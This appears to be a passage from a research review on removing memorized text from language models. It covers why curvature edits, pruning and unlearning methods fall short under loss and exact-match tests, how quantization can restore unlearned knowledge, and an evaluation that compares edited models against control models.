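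This is the best evidence that entanglement comes from how models are trained and is not unavoidable. But the separation was partial, and the group measured it by loss, so we do not know how many passages the models could still recite or whether altered prefixes would recover more. The method also requires identifying in advance which sequences are copies of one another. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had inconsistent identifiers, but much less well at 50%. The near-copies behind much of Pythia's recall, such as Bible verses in different translations, could be hard to label consistently.

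### What would a clean removal look like?

None of the methods for finished models has passed a demanding test of both forgetting and ability. Among the newer studies, only the one by Merullo and colleagues used altered prefixes, and only that one tested a wide range of skills. The researchers found substantial declines in two of those skills. The studies that report little or no damage measured only loss, perplexity or a single benchmark, so they might have missed such declines.

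Exact matching has the opposite weakness, since it can make forgetting look more complete than it is. After the curvature edit, OLMo-2 7B no longer reproduced the opening of the first Harry Potter novel exactly, but only because it wrote "Privet Drive, London" before continuing with the original words. Merullo and colleagues counted near matches and found that such cases were uncommon among their test passages. The papers on pruning heads and zeroing weights give no comparable count.

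Duan and colleagues' experiments with noise suggest that a passage can also remain in the weights when no tested prefix elicits it. Sasi cites a finding that quantizing a model after unlearning can restore knowledge that had seemed to be gone. If a routine step like quantization can undo unlearning, a model's failure to recite a passage right after unlearning is weak evidence that the information has been erased.

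Huang and colleagues' control models would provide a better standard. A researcher could apply a removal method to a treatment model that has memorized an inserted passage, then compare the result with the control model, which never saw the passage. If the removal was complete, the two models should assign the passage similar probabilities after any prefix. If the edited model assigns it a lower probability than the control does, the method has suppressed the passage instead of restoring the model's earlier state. The edited model should also match the control on facts, arithmetic and other skills.
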